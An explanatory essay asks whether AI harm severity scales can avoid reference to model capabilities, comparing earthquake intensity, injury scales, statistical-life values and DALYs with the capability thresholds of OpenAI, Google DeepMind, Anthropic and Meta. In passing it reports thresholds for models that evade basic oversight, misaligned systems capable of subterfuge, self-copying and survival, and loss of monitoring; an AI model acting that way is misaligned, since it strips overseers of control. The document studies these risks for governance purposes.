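# Can AI harm severity scales be defined without reference to specific capabilities?

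## What a harm severity scale measures

A harm severity scale ranks harmful events by how bad they are. Road-safety agencies rank injuries this way, from a bruise to a death, and seismologists rank the effects of earthquakes. Such a scale lets people compare events that have little else in common, decide which to deal with first, and attach duties to the worst, such as reporting them to a regulator. AI has created demand for similar scales. Developers have to decide which dangers justify holding a model back, legislatures have to decide which events a safety law covers, and insurers have to estimate how much they could have to pay.

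Many of the levels that these groups now use for AI mainly describe what a model can do, such as find an unknown software flaw, rather than the harm that could result. Whether a scale of AI harm could omit such descriptions depends on several distinct ideas that people usually call "danger".

### One outage, two causes

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, maintain its payment system. The agent changes a setting, and payments stop for six hours. Compensation, penalties and lost business cost the bank $40 million. At a second bank of the same size, a clerk mistypes the same setting, which also stops payments for six hours and costs the bank $40 million.

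The agent's *capability* is what it is able to do, in this case read the payment software's manual, write a change to its settings and run it. Its *affordances* are what its surroundings allow it to do. The bank gave the agent a login with permission to alter live settings, and an equally capable agent without that login could not have stopped any payments. Capability and affordances together make a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. Here the hazard is the power to halt every payment with one unreviewed command. *Exposure* is whatever the hazard can reach, here the customers, the shops and the payrolls due that morning. An outage before dawn on a Sunday would have affected fewer of them.

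*Harm* is the damage that people, organisations or things suffer. *Severity* is how bad the harm is, or would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. *Risk* combines severity with likelihood. If a bank expects a $40 million outage once in twenty years, its expected loss is $2 million a year, but the severity of the outage is still $40 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses "risk" in the same sense. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk thresholds as limits that typically combine a probability with a magnitude of harm, such as deaths or economic damage.

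*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives an example that shows how much exposure matters. In each of three cases, a self-driving car makes the same error of failing to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, the event is a *near miss*. If the junction is empty, there is neither harm nor a near miss, only a fault that could plausibly cause harm later.

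A harm scale gives the two bank outages the same score. A scale is *technology-neutral* if its wording gives the same outcome the same score whatever caused it. A capability tier rates the agent's model, so it can't be applied to the clerk, and it doesn't change if the bank revokes the agent's login. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release, although developers mostly rely on them.

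A record of AI harms also needs a *cause condition*, a rule that counts harm only if it came about in a listed way. Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events from an AI system's behaviour to a harm that would not have happened without that behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, and it need not malfunction, since people can use a working system to do damage. The framework excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check, although AI ran the train. It includes the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI model was slow to recognise a person crossing the road.

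By this test, the outage caused by the agent is an AI harm and the one caused by the clerk is not. If the agent proposed the change and a clerk approved it unread, the outage would probably still count as an AI harm, since nobody would have touched the setting without the proposal. The loss is $40 million in every case. The cause condition determines whether an event is recorded, but doesn't affect how severe it is rated.

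### Strength at the source and effect on the ground

Seismologists use separate scales for the strength of an earthquake and the harm it does. Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source. Each earthquake has one magnitude, wherever it is recorded, according to the United States Geological Survey's public explainer *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?* Intensity measures the shaking at a particular place, so one earthquake has many intensities, which generally fall with distance from the epicentre.

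The best-known intensity scale, the Modified Mercalli, runs from I to XII. USGS's *Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* explains that the lower values depend on how people feel the earthquake and the higher ones on damage to buildings, and that structural engineers usually help to assign values of VIII and above. Earthquakes of the same magnitude can differ greatly in intensity. USGS notes that an earthquake that kills many people in a crowded area may have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife in a remote area.

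A capability tier resembles an earthquake's magnitude because it describes the source and ignores what lies around it, while a harm scale resembles intensity. But magnitude is based on a physical quantity, and a list of a model's abilities is not. One step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, and two steps about 1,000 times, according to Lumen Learning's *Define and compare magnitude versus intensity*. Seismologists also assign a magnitude after the ground has moved, whereas a developer assigns a tier to a model that may not have harmed anyone yet. Effect scales are weakest when there are no effects to observe. Assigning a Mercalli value to a quiet fault requires estimating how strong an earthquake the fault could produce and what stands nearby.

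### Order and amount

The numbers on a scale may carry more or less information than they seem to. The standard account, S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), treats measurement as assigning numerals to things by rule, and sorts scales by how far the numerals can be changed without losing information. On a *nominal* scale the numerals are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts. An *ordinal* scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, gives only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is harmless, and the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 could as well be 1, 2, 50, 1,000. On an *interval* scale equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention, so an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*.

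A *ratio* scale has a true zero, and the only change that loses no information is multiplying every value by the same constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. Counts of deaths and sums of money are on ratio scales, so we can say that an $80 million outage costs twice as much as a $40 million one.

Most severity scales are ordinal, so level 4 need not be twice as severe as level 2. American safety agencies, for example, grade road injuries on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 0 (no injury) to 6 (fatal). To estimate the cost of crashes, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, assigns each level a fraction of the value it gives to preventing a death. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) gives the fractions below, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

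| Level | Description | Fraction of a death | Multiple of the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 0.003 | – |
| 2 | Moderate | 0.047 | 15.7 |
| 3 | Serious | 0.105 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Severe | 0.266 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Critical | 0.593 | 2.2 |
| 6 | Fatal | 1 | 1.7 |

Level 4 comes out at about 5.7 times level 2, which can't be inferred from the numerals. Averaging the levels is misleading for the same reason. Two people with level 3 injuries have a mean level of 3, and so do one person at level 5 and one at level 1. By the fractions, the first pair's injuries equal 0.21 of a death and the second pair's about 0.60, nearly three times as much. An insurer or regulator that tracked the "average severity" of AI incidents from year to year could make this mistake without noticing it, but could avoid it by counting the incidents at each level.

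Stevens advised caution about averaging ranks but did not want to outlaw it, because it often leads to useful results in practice. Statisticians have disputed his whole typology. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to decide which statistics are permissible. The arithmetic of the two pairs does not depend on that dispute.

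Anyone designing a severity scale must also choose how to grade an event that hurts several people. The FMCSA first classes each crash by its worst injury, then counts the injured separately. A crash with one death and a crash with ten are both classed as fatal, so a scale that used only the worst injury would not distinguish them.

### Deaths, money and lost rights

The injury scale only ranks injuries. The fractions in the table turn that ranking into amounts, and they had to come from a separate judgement about how injuries compare with death. A scale for AI needs more such judgements, because AI can cause deaths, financial losses and violations of rights, sometimes in a single case.

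The usual way to compare deaths with money is the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines it as the extra cost that people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. The department infers the amounts mainly from the higher wages that workers receive for riskier jobs. Analysts in the 1960s and 1970s had used the victim's expected earnings, which left out most of what a life is worth to family and friends.

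The US Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, given in *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, the $40 million outage is as severe as 2.8 deaths. Many people will find this comparison offensive, and the method gives some reason for caution. The department stresses that it values reductions in risk, not life itself, so scoring deaths that have already happened goes beyond the figure's intended use. The department also assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk, but accepts that this fails once the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income. The figure is therefore a poor guide to a catastrophe in which each person faces a high chance of dying.

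Health economists use a non-monetary unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is the loss of one year of life free of disability. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. For deaths, it is the number of deaths at each age multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at that age. For illness and injury, it is the number of years lived with a condition multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (a loss equal to death). A death with 45 years of life remaining counts as 45 DALYs, and one with ten years remaining counts as ten. The transport department counts the two deaths equally because it uses a single value regardless of age. Measurement cannot determine which choice is right. The bank outage scores zero DALYs unless it damages somebody's health.

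The weights come from people's judgements and have changed a great deal. The weight for blindness fell from 0.600 to 0.195 in the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates health losses, and the apparent importance of cataracts fell with it, according to *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health*. Blindness had not become easier to live with, and *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* traces the fall to the survey's wording. Earlier studies had asked who was "more disabled", while the new one asked who was "less healthy", and many respondents thought of blind people as healthy people who cannot see. The World Health Organization later settled on 0.338. Other weights also changed sharply. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* lists a drop for poisoning from 0.611 to 0.171 between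 the 1990 and 2010 studies, and a rise for severe diarrhoea from 0.119 to 0.281.

Lost rights are even harder to measure. Hoffmann and Frase class them as intangible harms, which an outsider cannot directly observe, and their annotators disagreed over these far more often than over deaths. One of their cases includes both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of child-benefit fraud. The stopped benefits and resulting debts can be measured in money. But the model also treated a second nationality as a sign of likely fraud, and that wrong has no established monetary value. Their framework does not cover the severity of harm, which Hoffmann and Frase left to later work.

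A scale's designers can handle such a wrong in two ways. They can put a price or a weight on it, which raises the problems that the blindness figures illustrate. Or they can give rights a separate column with its own levels and let the highest level in any column set the score. The second way still requires somebody to decide that a level 3 loss of rights is as bad as a level 3 loss of money, and the resulting scale only ranks harms.

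Leaving a harm without a number can also make it easier to ignore. GBH reported in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (January 2026) that the US Environmental Protection Agency had stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency maintains that it still considers those benefits, and Jeffrey Holmstead, a former head of its air office, pointed out that no law obliges it to weigh them in a particular way. But the first rule to follow the new practice still gave the costs to industry in dollars, and the environmental lawyer Richard Revesz argued that benefits without a comparable figure are easier to ignore. For scales, Revesz's argument is stronger, because a total can include only the harms that have been given amounts.

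### The question in three parts

A good scale should be *comparable*, meaning that the same score represents the same harm across systems and years. The comparison of the agent and the clerk is a test across systems. Comparability across years is harder to achieve. Seismologists have changed scales, and USGS lists the 1906 San Francisco earthquake at an estimated magnitude of 8.3 on the Richter scale and 7.7 on the newer moment magnitude scale. The value of money also changes every year. Some American state laws set thresholds in deaths and dollars, and a fixed threshold of $1 billion equalled about 110 statistical lives at the US transport department's value for 2012, but about 70 at its value for 2025.

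Whether AI harm severity scales can do without capabilities is really three questions, and a scale may pass on one and fail on another.

The first concerns the *unit of harm*, which is what the scale counts. The bank's scale counts dollars, and others may count deaths, injuries or people affected. Can the designers define the unit, and the steps from one level to the next, without mentioning what an AI system can do?

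A severity scale can also refer to a capability through its cause condition, which determines which harms count as AI harms. Hoffmann and Frase's condition refers to the behaviour of an AI system in general. A narrower condition might count deaths only if a model had helped someone build a weapon. The scale would then depend on a specific capability, even though its unit was simply deaths. The remaining question is whether a rule can identify AI harms without a list of abilities.

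The last question is whether *advance classification*, placing a system on the scale before it has caused any harm, is possible without capability tests. The day before the outage, there was no $40 million harm to measure. The bank could have looked at the agent's permissions, the sums passing through the system each hour, and what clerks' errors had cost in the past. It could also have tested what the agent was able to do. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability tests easier to carry out than risk estimates, for which frontier AI has little historical data.

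## Capability thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Most large developers have chosen capability tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks. These frameworks all use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the company would need new safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also describe the harm they want their thresholds to prevent, in terms ranging from a dollar amount to a comparison with COVID-19. None of the three frameworks classifies a model by that description alone.

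### OpenAI's two harm figures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The definition doesn't refer to any model capability, so it could also apply to a disaster that doesn't involve AI, such as a dam failure.

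OpenAI uses the definition to choose which abilities to watch, not to grade harms. An area of ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's outcome-based framework. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to a harm, and the harm must be severe as the footnote defines it. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

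The testing criterion can keep even an enormous harm off the list. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons among its "Research Categories", which cover abilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that do no direct harm. A nuclear explosion in a city would far exceed the harm threshold, so the reason is presumably that OpenAI cannot yet measure the relevant abilities rigorously.

Each Tracked Category has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The levels therefore differ in how new the danger is, and only sometimes in how large it is. In biology, OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks of known kinds and Critical with a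 possible toll of millions of deaths. In cybersecurity, it puts no number on the harm at either level. In self-improvement, the associated danger is that oversight could fall behind the pace of research, which is a source of later harms rather than a harm in itself. High ratings in different categories do not represent similar amounts of damage.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It takes its harm figures from Californian law and covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach, so both definitions are in use.

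If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the older threshold is 40 times as high as the newer one for deaths and 200 times as high for money. The two documents also imply different exchange rates between lives and dollars. The newer threshold puts 50 deaths on the same level as $1 billion, or $20 million per death, which is not far above the US transport department's figure of $14.2 million. The older one puts 2,000 deaths on the same level as $200 billion, or $100 million per death. This comparison is rough because the older definition also counts grave injuries. OpenAI may not have intended to set a rate, but any scale that puts a number of deaths and a sum of money on the same level implies one.

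With harm thresholds so different, one might expect different lines between models. The three tiers for cyber offence in the newer document are as follows, in general terms:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or materially assist attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Give small organisations a substantial boost by removing the bottlenecks that keep attacks from growing, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
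| 3 | With tools but no human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

All three tiers describe what a model can do, without mentioning deaths, money or the number of people affected. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, even though the harm figures in the two documents differ at least fortyfold. OpenAI could defend keeping nearly the same thresholds on the grounds that a model able to help kill thousands could also help kill 51, but a model might contribute to 51 deaths without reaching Tier 2. OpenAI uses the harm figures to decide which risks each document covers, and sets the tiers by a separate judgement about abilities.

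Even these tiers depend partly on affordances. Tier 3 assumes that somebody has equipped the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 the first model that the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement attaches the condition "with the right tools and access".

### Google DeepMind's undefined "severe"

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) starts from the harm and works back to the model. Analysts identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then define a *Critical Capability Level* as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. For example, if the path were an extortion gang shutting down a region's hospitals, the analysts would ask what the gang can't currently do, and the level would be the least help from a model that could fill that gap.

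Version 3.1 added a lower kind of threshold, the *Tracked Capability Level*, for models that may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models that could evade basic oversight.

The two weapons levels are unusual because neither definition names an ability. A model reaches the Critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the Tracked level if it gives the same people uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. Any kind of help would count if it led to enough harm, so the boundary between the levels depends entirely on the words "severe" and "significant".

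Google defines neither word. The framework's glossary explains both kinds of level, safety cases, alert thresholds and several types of test, but nothing in the framework sets a number of deaths or dollars for severe harm. A reader can't tell whether an attack that killed 200 people would count as severe. The omission matters more because Google DeepMind (2025) describes the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity".

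When a model reaches a Critical level, Google prepares a *safety case*, an assessable argument that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. Outside reviewers also have to supply a definition of severe harm before they can judge that argument. If one set the threshold at 50 deaths and another at 5,000, they could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence without either misreading the framework.

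Google's weapons level refers to expected harm, so it resembles a risk threshold without a number. In practice, however, Google applies it through "early warning evaluations", which measure dangerous capabilities and which the company regards as the most direct evidence that a model has reached a level.

Google also leaves harm out of its definition for AI research. A model reaches the first research level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google includes this because fast progress could weaken society's ability to manage every other AI risk.

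### Anthropic's plain meaning

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean risks of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It uses the term "in its plain meaning", does not adopt any statute's definition, and uses separate documents to address laws that set specific figures.

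Anthropic does use figures when it addresses lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported in October 2026 on a confidential draft of the company's proposal to Congress, which Politico had obtained. The draft sets a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Like OpenAI, Anthropic defines catastrophe on a much larger scale in its own policy than it does for legislation.

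A policy concerned with threats to human survival has less need for an exact figure, because such events would exceed any threshold that anyone would set. Smaller disasters are harder to classify, since the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" does not settle whether the word covers an attack that killed 10,000 people.

Only one of Anthropic's four thresholds has a benchmark for severity. It concerns AI systems that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A footnote limits it to weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". This comparison describes an outcome without referring to any capability, and most readers have some idea of the pandemic's scale. But the pandemic killed millions of people, closed schools and cut economic output, and Anthropic does not say which of these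 consequences a comparable event would have to match.

Another threshold covers misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Much of this threshold concerns how a system is used and what it can access, so an equally capable model without that access would not meet it.

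The threshold for automated research is the most exact, and it doesn't refer to harm. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice the pace it would have had without significant help from AI. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold.

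Such precision did not make the threshold easy to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR, which had reviewed the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. A company can also meet a capability threshold without any particular model meeting it. On 9 November Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced in a financial filing that the company had met it, judging by what it expected from future models.

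Anthropic once had something closer to a single scale. Its first policy, in 2023, used "AI Safety Levels" as labels for both models and the safeguards they required. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each next level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, no longer listed the controls that future models would need, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid. Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, and still uses the levels as names for safeguards already in place.

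Anthropic's move away from a common set of levels matters for severity scales, because placing a biological ability and a research ability at the same level implies that they are about equally dangerous. Anthropic found no natural levels and now lists dangers separately.

The rewrite also loosened the policy's promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise that Anthropic will follow the recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation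 GovAI, says that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company would not keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Baselines that age

Many of these thresholds concern *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Measuring uplift requires specifying what resources the person would have without the model, and the companies have chosen different baselines.

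| Threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| Google, misuse levels | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, automated research | The pace of progress without significant help from AI |

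Because the baseline date is fixed, OpenAI can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, and a higher rating means a more helpful model. But the ratings gradually become a poorer measure of what a release would change. Suppose a new model helps a novice exactly as much as ten others that anyone can already download. Its uplift is large relative to the tools of 2021 but zero relative to today's. The test also gets harder to run, because the comparison group must work without AI and may include people who learned their skills from it.

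The alternative is to compare each model with whatever is available at the time. Anthropic calls this *marginal risk analysis*. Google uses it to decide whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another company's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. Google may also accept weaker security for its model on similar grounds.

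That reasoning can be correct for every release and still permit a large rise in total risk. If each of five successive models raises expected harm by 10 per cent over the one before, no single increase looks large, but expected harm rises by 61 per cent overall. Anthropic partly guards against this by committing to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. When an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report.

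Better defences cause a different problem, which varies with the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on whether a novice could create a known threat, so better vaccines would reduce deaths from that threat without changing the rating. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to "hardened" systems, so the same model might fall below the threshold once defenders had fixed enough flaws, unless the standard for "hardened" rose too. Google's misuse levels refer to expected harm, which falls when defences improve. This wording follows harm most closely, but applying it faithfully would mean estimating the harm again whenever defences changed.

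### Acting before any harm

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can use them before anyone is hurt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. It based this on a few days of its own tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating three weeks later.

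On 7 August, a harm scale could have rated Astra only by forecasting its harms, and new dangers have no past losses on which to base a forecast. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly observes that protection against new risks may require safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". The Astra case is good evidence that a threshold can prompt early action, but it is unknown whether that action prevented any harm, as is usually true of successful precautions.

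Capability thresholds also put pressure on the companies that adopt them. One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an early goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that has publicly called an ability unsafe without particular protections has a reason to build them before its models gain that ability. A harm threshold such as "more than 50 deaths" doesn't give engineers a comparable target, because it doesn't specify which protections to build.

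### Proxies and revisions

The main weakness of these thresholds is that they measure harm only indirectly. A test score is evidence of an ability, but an attack also needs an attacker, materials or access, and a target that fails to defend itself. OpenAI accepts in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that its evaluations before release measure "proxies". Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but they can't establish that it has, so the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. The company also treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools or prompting may draw out more.

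The closer a model gets to a capability threshold, the harder it is to judge whether the model has crossed it. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the company's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The thresholds also keep changing. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint instead, because it had concluded that the level it had specified did not warrant those safeguards. It split its research threshold in two in March 2025 and revised the current version in April and July 2026, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of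 the four thresholds since the previous report. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new *Preparedness Framework*, but the company still applied the existing threshold to Astra in September.

Some of these revisions are ordinary learning, and a company that never corrected a bad threshold would be worse. But each revision makes ratings from different years harder to compare. A limit of 50 deaths doesn't need rewording when models improve. Harm definitions also change, as with OpenAI's two figures, but progress in AI doesn't cause those changes.

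Capability tiers can also miss harm that comes from ordinary abilities. Whichever OpenAI model was involved in the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was rated below Critical or not rated at all. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any area, took no part. The bank's agent is a clearer example because its mistake took no special skill. If 26 banks gave the agent the same login and it made the same mistake at all of them on one morning, the losses would total $1.04 billion, which is above the harm threshold in OpenAI's newer framework. The agent could still be in the lowest cyber tier, because those tiers rate skill at attacking systems and its mistake did not involve an attack.

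## Meta's outcome-based framework and numerical risk thresholds

A framework that started from losses and worked back to their causes might catch such a case. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophes, though it still rates models by their abilities. Researchers at GovAI have proposed a numerical limit on the probability of a loss of a given size, which is closer to a pure measure of harm. Applying such a limit requires estimating losses in advance, and other researchers published detailed attempts at this in 2025 and 2026.

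### From catastrophe to rating

Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, replaced a version from February 2025. Meta first defines catastrophic outcomes. For each one it describes *threat scenarios*, the chains of events that could lead there, and then the abilities a model would need to play its part. It tests for those abilities before adding safeguards, and rates the model Moderate or lower, High, or Critical. Meta chose this order because it expects the catastrophes to change less than the abilities of models do. Its first cyber outcome goes through these steps:

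| Step | Content | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An easier or cheaper cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Harm, and a change in attackers' costs |
| Threat scenario | AI contributes substantially to breaking into a system with typical security, for much less money or time than without frontier AI | A path to the harm, and uplift |
| Enabling capabilities | Running a whole intrusion undetected, mass-producing personalised phishing messages, writing malware that evades common defences, mapping complex networks quickly | Abilities |
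| Rating | High if releasing the model could contribute substantially to the scenario | A judgement based mainly on tests of abilities |

The only measure of harm in the chain is "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and Meta doesn't quantify either one. Readers can't tell whether a $50 million ransom would count, and Google's undefined "severe" has the same problem.

Meta's numerical thresholds appear in its tests, which measure hacking skill. Meta begins with capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of text. A model gets ten attempts at each exercise and needs to succeed only once. If it scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. If all the exercises were equally hard, a model that succeeded on just 13 per cent of its attempts would reach the 75 per cent threshold.

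If a model reaches the bar in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and moves on to harder tests, such as attacks on a simulated corporate network. One complete attack in ten attempts, without setting off the standard alarms, is enough to confirm the rating. Meta never converts the result into deaths or dollars. Such a model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, but that inference would be the same whether "significant" meant $10 million or $10 billion.

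Other parts of the framework bring in capabilities earlier, when defining the outcomes. Meta's second cyber outcome is the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, causing casualties or losses, so the ability is part of the outcome. The outcomes for chemical and biological weapons concern who could obtain or develop such weapons, not how many people would die. For loss of control, the outcomes are failures of oversight, such as losing the ability to monitor a model in operation. Meta explains that it cannot foresee many of the harms that might follow, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually occur. The method therefore starts from harm only where someone can specify the harm in advance.

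Meta's description that depends least on AI is large-scale death, injury or property damage from the operation of physical systems, which could apply to a runaway crane as well as a swarm of drones. Meta includes it only as an example of emerging risks, which it does not yet rate models against because the available tests are too immature. OpenAI's list has the same gap.

Meta's outcomes also restrict how the harm is caused. If the same agent made the same mistake at 26 banks, their combined loss of $1.04 billion could well count as significant financial loss. But all three cyber outcomes require an attack, an exploited flaw or a fraud, and the agent's mistake involved none of these.

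### How much a model must add

The rating also depends on how large a part a model must play in a threat scenario. In the 2025 version, Meta considered whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. For most purposes, it now considers whether the model could "substantially contribute" to it. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor in the outcome, and a substantially contributing one as a material factor.

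Suppose a gang could use any of three companies' models to break into hospital networks. Because the gang could switch models, arguably none of them uniquely enables the attack, but each could still be a material factor. The newer test therefore covers more models, and a developer can't avoid it by arguing that a competitor's model would have worked too. It is also vaguer, since Meta doesn't specify how much cheaper or faster an attack has to become before a model's contribution is substantial.

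Meta relaxed the consequences at the same time. A Critical rating used to mean "Stop", and a High rating used to mean "Do not release". Meta may now go ahead in both cases if it can show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. For a release, they must reduce it to the level of a Moderate model. More models can reach High under the new wording, but Meta must hold back a model in fewer cases. One part of the Critical level keeps the older phrase. That part covers a release that would uniquely enable a threat scenario when Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

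Ratings also depend on the planned release, so the same model can be High for one kind of release and Moderate for another. For internal use, Meta tests the model alone. If it plans to offer the model through an app or a programming interface, it adds tools and supporting software. If it plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it also tests the model after further training, which outsiders could do themselves.

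New tools can require a new assessment even if the underlying model stays the same. Meta commits to publishing a new report when an addition such as code execution materially increases a released model's abilities in the dangerous areas. It also commits to updating a report if a change in circumstances, such as greater affordances, materially alters its earlier assessment, and gives the example of publishing the weights of a previously closed model. Smaller modifications keep the old rating. These commitments apply to Meta's own releases, so a bank that gave one of Meta's models a login to its live payment system would not by itself trigger a new report.

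### A limit on likelihood

Meta's three "risk thresholds" specify neither a probability nor an amount of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reserve the term for limits that combine the two. In their example, an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals will use it to cause X amount of economic damage.

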